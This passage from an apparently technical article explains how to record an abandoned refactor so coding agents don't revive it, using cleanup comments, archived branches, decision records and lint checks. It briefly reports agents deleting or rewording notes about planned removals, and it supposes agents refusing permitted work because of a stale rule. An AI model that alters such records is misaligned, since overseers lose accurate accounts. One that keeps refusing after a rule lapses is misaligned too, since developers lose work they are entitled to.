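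Lopopolo's team at OpenAI first tried one large AGENTS.md, which became "a graveyard of stale rules" that agents couldn't distinguish from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. It also keeps active and completed plans in separate folders, which may help keep agents from resuming old plans. A third folder could do the same for dropped plans.

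### Temporal's cleanup notes

Whenever Temporal's engineers wrote temporary code for the migration, they also added a comment beginning `CLEANUP-NOTE` that explained what the code was for and what to do with it when the migration finished. Several weeks later, an agent searched for the marker, read each comment and carried out the instructions. The final removal touched several dozen files and took one working session.

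Oh and Ortman estimate that most of the old code would otherwise have stayed for another year, but they had nothing to compare the work with, so they don't claim a measured saving. They credit the timing of the notes. The engineer who wrote each one still knew why the code existed, so nobody had to work that out later.

Temporal knew from the start that this code would go, whereas someone who begins a refactor usually expects the new code to stay. A note in the orders module would therefore have to cover the possibility of failure:

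```
# CLEANUP-NOTE: trial of the Result style, behind use_result_api.
# If we drop the trial, delete this path and keep cancel_order.
```

The comment doesn't record whether the team has dropped the trial, so an agent would still need to find that decision elsewhere. Once it has the decision, it can identify which path to delete.

Agents can also damage comments. *How I use AI agents to write code* (2025), a programmer's account of using Claude Code, reports that agents delete notes about planned removals or reword them until the original meaning is unclear. A reviewer can list any lines containing the marker that a branch removed or changed:

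```
git diff main...HEAD | grep '^-.*CLEANUP-NOTE'
```

### Other ways to record the decision

The options differ mainly in when an agent would see them.

| Form | When an agent sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | At the start of a session, if the harness loads it | Agents may keep following it after the plan changes |
| Comment beside the code | When it opens the file or searches for the marker | An agent may delete or reword it |
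| Deleted code | It finds nothing to copy | The reason disappears too |
| Closed branch | When it looks up the branch or pull request | Code already on main is unaffected |
| Deprecation marker | When it reads the definition or runs a checker | Editor warnings may not reach it |
| Decision record | When another file or a search leads to it | It may find an older record first |
| Lint rule | After it has written the code | It catches only what a pattern can match |

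#### Deleting the code

If the developer is sure the refactor is abandoned, deleting the Result code is probably the best single step. All 12 handlers would then use exceptions for errors, and agents almost always copy the local pattern when it is consistent. Git would keep the old version.

The remaining risk is that an agent later proposes Result as a new idea. The commit that deletes the code can record why the team rejected it. *Lore* proposes adding labelled lines to commit messages for this purpose:

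```
Remove the unused Result path from orders

Rejected: Result return values | callers ignored returned errors
Directive: Raise exceptions in new handlers
```

An agent could find the message with `git log --grep='^Rejected:' -- orders/`. The record stays attached to the change it explains, but an agent that never searches the log won't see it. The proposal hasn't been tested yet. Its author suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with these messages and one without, and count how often agents propose rejected approaches again.

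#### Closing the branch

A bot closed the pull request for `result-everywhere` without giving a decision, so the developer should add one, such as "We dropped the Result style. Please don't revive this branch." They can then save the commits under a tag and delete the branch from the server:

```
git tag archive/result-everywhere origin/result-everywhere
git push origin archive/result-everywhere
git push origin --delete result-everywhere
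```

Once an abandoned branch has been tagged and deleted from the server, an agent that lists the server's branches will no longer find it, and anyone who wants the commits can still get them from the tag. Developers may still have local copies of the branch.

#### Deprecation markers

A deprecation marker labels code that still runs but that people should stop using. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes a system that links code to written requirements. When someone marks a requirement as deprecated, the code that refers to it still compiles, but the editor shows a warning at each reference.

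Recent versions of Python have a similar marker, `warnings.deprecated`, which the developer could attach to the `Result` class to warn agents that the newer style isn't the current one. An agent that works through a terminal may not see an editor's warnings, so its instructions should include running the type checker. The agent also can't learn from the marker alone whether to remove the existing uses, so the marker's message should refer to issue 482.

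#### Decision records

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes an architecture decision record as a short document that gives a decision's context, status and consequences. The status can be proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded, and teams keep superseded records instead of deleting them. The developer can use the record to explain what the team tried and why it stopped.

If a team keeps old records, an agent can find the wrong one. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, an agent quoted an architectural decision from a log although a newer entry had reversed it. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, labels such decisions as superseded in search results and leaves them out of its summary of current decisions. A team that uses plain files can mark the record that introduced Result as superseded by hand and link it to the new one.

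Background documents alone may not be enough. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) reports on eight months of work with Claude Code on a codebase of 633,000 lines. In three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed but was dormant, even though the design documents were in its context each time. The project then added an inventory that agents had to consult before proposing anything new, along with warnings headed "DO-NOT-REBUILD" that named the existing subsystem. The proposals stopped, but both changes were made at once, so Helwig can't tell which one helped.

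That agent was inclined to rebuild something dormant, and an agent in the orders module might be inclined to complete it. In both cases, a direct warning when the agent is deciding seems more useful than a long explanation somewhere in the context.

#### Lint rules

A linter is a program that checks source code against fixed rules. For the orders module, a short script could run before each merge:

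```
if git diff main...HEAD -- orders/ | grep -q '^+.*Result('; then
  echo "We dropped Result in orders/. Raise an exception. See issue 482."
  exit 1
fi
```

The script rejects any branch that adds a call to `Result(` in `orders/`, including a merge of `result-everywhere`, but accepts the four existing handlers as they are. It would also reject a change that only reindents an old call, so someone might occasionally have to override it. The error message includes instructions for what the agent should do instead, a technique Lopopolo's team uses in its linters.

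*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that automatically turns the lines of an instruction file into checks like this one, which developers can edit before using. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that it raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Many teams could turn some of their rules into checks. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 58 confirmed cases of instruction files containing conventions that a linter would normally enforce.

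A check can't replace the written line, because an agent that sees only the error learns about the decision after writing the handler in the wrong style. A check that searches for `Result(` also won't catch an agent that rebuilds the same idea under another name.

### Keeping the record up to date

Temporal's rule about adding up usage values named the test that enforced it. About a month later, a colleague deleted both together because a database migration had made them unnecessary. But another of the company's instruction files, on adding a new kind of usage record, still tells agents to edit files that the migration deleted and to test something that no longer exists. Oh and Ortman admit that it "is wrong right now".

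In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study of one repository over about six weeks, stale documentation accounted for 48 of 118 recorded failures. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the documentation, a single run found about half of the 47 known stale statements. Regular audits are worthwhile, but any one audit may miss outdated notes.

Rules can also become unnecessary when agents stop making the mistakes that prompted them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without their fixes. Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, an outdated count reappeared in the documentation whenever the automatic check was absent. Each condition had only three runs, so the results justify retesting old rules after a change of model, but not deleting them.

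The developer should delete the orders note along with the `use_result_api` flag. A script in the test suite could fail if the flag has gone from the code but the note remains. If the team revives the Result style and forgets the note, agents will probably keep refusing to extend that style. So an agent that finds developers' commits adding Result code after 2 December 2026 should ask whether the decision still stands.
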